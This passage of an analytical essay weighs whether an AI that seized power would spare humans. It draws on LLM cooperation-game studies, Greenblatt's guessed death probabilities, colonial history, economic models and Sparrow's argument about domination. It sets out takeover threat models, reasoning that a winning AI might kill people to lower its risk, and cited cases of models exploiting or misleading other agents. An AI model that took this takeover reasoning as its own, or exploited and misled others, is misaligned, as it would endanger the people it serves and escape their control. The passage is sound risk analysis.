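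*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which compares 25 models, provides the closest match to a rival losing its power. The models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A player betrayed in the last round had no chance to retaliate.

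| Player | Cooperation before the last round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | began at 99 to 100 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | began at 87 per cent, above 54 per cent through round 9 | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3 per cent in every round | below 3 per cent |
| People in similar experiments | declines over time | usually 10 to 20 per cent |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved like an extreme version of the proselfs in the Leiden experiments, who were fair mainly to people who could hurt them. Claude Opus 4.6 often kept cooperating when it had nothing to fear, which could mean that it valued cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso notes that it may just not have applied the reasoning that favours betrayal in the last round. Results for one model are also weak evidence about its successors. Over successive generations, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's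 smaller models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

Games between models of different ability are less encouraging. In repeated ultimatum bargaining, *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that stronger models consistently got more out of weaker ones. In the simulated societies of *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), some models had more authority than others, and the case studies include agents that exploited that power or misled other agents.

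A model's play may not reveal what it values. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the preferences models stated when asked with those that best explained their choices in games. The two often differed, and the choices implied almost no altruism. The other player still did well in some games, because a player who pursues its own payoff can sometimes help a partner too.

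Some models may also be reproducing the results of experiments in their training data. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the ultimatum game so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points. Such a player should refuse any offer below 40, but only one of the twelve models started refusing at that threshold. A model that ignores the payoffs may split money equally because fair people do so in the studies it was trained on.

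Above all, these models lost nothing by sharing, because the money was imaginary and they had nothing to spend it on. Einwiller and colleagues mention this lack of self-interest and a habit of giving safe answers as possible reasons for the equal splits. In the rule, c was close to 0 for these models, so their generosity is weak evidence of how large w is. A better test would give a model a task that it works hard to complete, then let it do slightly better by harming somebody who can't respond. Even that test would not show how a far more capable system would act once nobody could switch it off.

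### Deaths during the contest and after it

The fourth premise, that humans would survive until the rivalry ended, gets less attention than the third. Greenblatt separates deaths in the takeover from deaths in the industrial expansion afterwards, and adds a third possibility, that the AI actively wants to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. He guesses that if a takeover happens, about half of all people will die, averaged over the possible outcomes. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent.

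| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths | Would slight concern prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% of people in expectation, including extinction | usually |
| An AI that wants to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction | no |
| The takeover, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | about 25% of people in expectation | hardly |

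Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so his numbers are guesses. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward it. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because of impatience, races between AIs or mistakes. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. After allowing for AIs that care more than slightly and AIs that do not want to expand quickly, he estimates about a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity.

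The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent estimate for the chance of even slight concern. One reader who found the reasoning sensible put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough falls from about 70 per cent to 12. Nobody has evidence that could settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

Slight concern helps much less during a takeover because the AI could then have to give up much more to spare people. Suppose that leaving most humans alive would raise the AI's chance of losing by one percentage point. If winning is worth 1 to the AI, sparing them lowers its expected payoff by 0.01, which is ten million times a billionth. An AI with only slight concern would not accept that. Greenblatt and Christiano both think a weaker AI would be more dangerous in this respect, because it would have more trouble winning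 without killing people. For a very powerful AI, sparing humans might add almost no risk.

Colonial history supports this worry. The Indigenous populations of Australia and Canada had probably fallen by more than two thirds by 1901. Most of the recognition that people now cite as progress went to the descendants of the minority who survived the contest. Disease caused many of the deaths, and slightly kinder settlers would still have spread it.

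It is also unclear when humans would stop being rivals, since they could still try to build another superintelligence after losing. Soares thinks it would be easier for an AI to kill them than to watch them forever. A commenter replied that posting several AI guards for every human would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. If so, the AI could end the rivalry without killing anyone, but humans would live under permanent guard.

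### What an AI takeover would lack

The colonial comparison is useful only if what made victors kinder would also be present after an AI takeover. Four things probably helped defeated peoples, and at most some of them would apply to an AI.

The defeated had the advantage of sharing a human psychology with the victors. Settlers could recognize grief or hunger in an Indigenous family because they had felt both themselves, and some married into Indigenous communities. An AI doesn't share human evolutionary history, but it may pick up something like sympathy from human writing. The generous splits in dictator games are weak evidence that it could.

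Weaker groups also had sympathizers among the people who defeated them. Las Casas lobbied kings, and a committed fifth of British voters helped keep their country fighting the slave trade. If one AI took over and ran as millions of copies, all the copies might have the same values, leaving no minority to persuade the rest. If many different AIs took over, they would be more like a human society. A small faction that cared about humans might then be able to keep them alive with its own share of resources, since doing so would take so little. But different AIs would also be more likely to race or fight one another, and Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die.

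The biggest difference is that humans could not put pressure on the AI later. The Nisga'a sued, Māori marched and occupied land, and Ojibwe fishers had a federal treaty that Wisconsin could not repeal. All of them used institutions that the dominant group also depended on. An AI with effectively all power would not depend on such institutions, so p would fall to 0 and stay there. Pressure explains much of the recognition Indigenous peoples won, so the colonial record probably makes life after a takeover look better than it would be.

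Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even an AI with no concern for humans might spare them because it wants what they produce. He imagines an AI that needs zinc to make paperclips, while humans own the zinc. The AI gains most if it steals the zinc without being punished, less if it buys the zinc, and least if it steals and humans punish it, so it will buy if it expects punishment. Humans will punish theft if they lose less by doing so than by letting it go.

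Thompson then imagines humans getting weaker step by step. If they can't punish an AI but can move to a rival one, each AI limits what it takes to keep them from leaving. If a single AI has trapped them, it still has a reason to let them keep enough to go on working, like a dictator who expects to collect taxes for years. If the AI has no long-term interest in humans, they can refuse to produce more than they need to live on. That leaves little to steal, so an AI willing to wait would do better to pay in advance for goods that humans will make later. The worst outcome requires an AI that thinks only about the short term and that humans can neither punish nor escape.

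The argument works only if humans produce more for the AI than it could get by using their land, energy and bodies for something else. Yudkowsky makes this point about Native Americans: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." That fits the history of the United States, where settlers mostly wanted the land without the people. Colonists who wanted workers, as in Spanish Peru or on Australian cattle stations, had more reason to keep Indigenous people nearby, but they used forced labour or paid very little. Thompson himself notes that humans do worse at each step of his model. A superintelligence could probably build machines that worked better than people, so human labour would offer at most temporary protection.

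### Living by permission

Suppose all four premises are true and humans live comfortably under an AI that is mildly fond of them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks this would still be a disaster. His paper *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that if humans were lucky, the computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that humans would still be pets even if their owners were kind.

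Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices whenever it likes, without having to take their interests into account. A slave with a gentle master is unfree even when the master does not interfere, because the master always could. Laws do not dominate the people who live under them if those people can contest them and, in the last resort, overthrow the government. Humans could neither contest a superintelligence's decisions nor overthrow it. Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real possibility has a strong reason to stop research that might lead to it.

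Sparrow doubts that anyone could escape this objection by building a superintelligence that could never want to harm humans, or that something with fixed desires would count as a real agent. Permanently fixing its goals would also lock in any mistake its makers had made about what humans want. Nesov is less worried, and compares life inside a superintelligent order to life under the laws of physics, which nobody can break but which do not force anyone's decisions. The comparison leaves out Sparrow's main concern, which is that a superintelligence could decide to treat people differently.

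Sparrow argues that domination, even by a kind master, is a loss, and estimates of deaths leave it out. His argument does not show that domination is as bad as extinction, and few people would choose to die to avoid it. American tribes still live with a version of this loss because Congress can override their laws, but the Menominee could at least lobby politicians who needed votes. Humans who wanted an AI to reverse a decision could only hope that it changed its mind.
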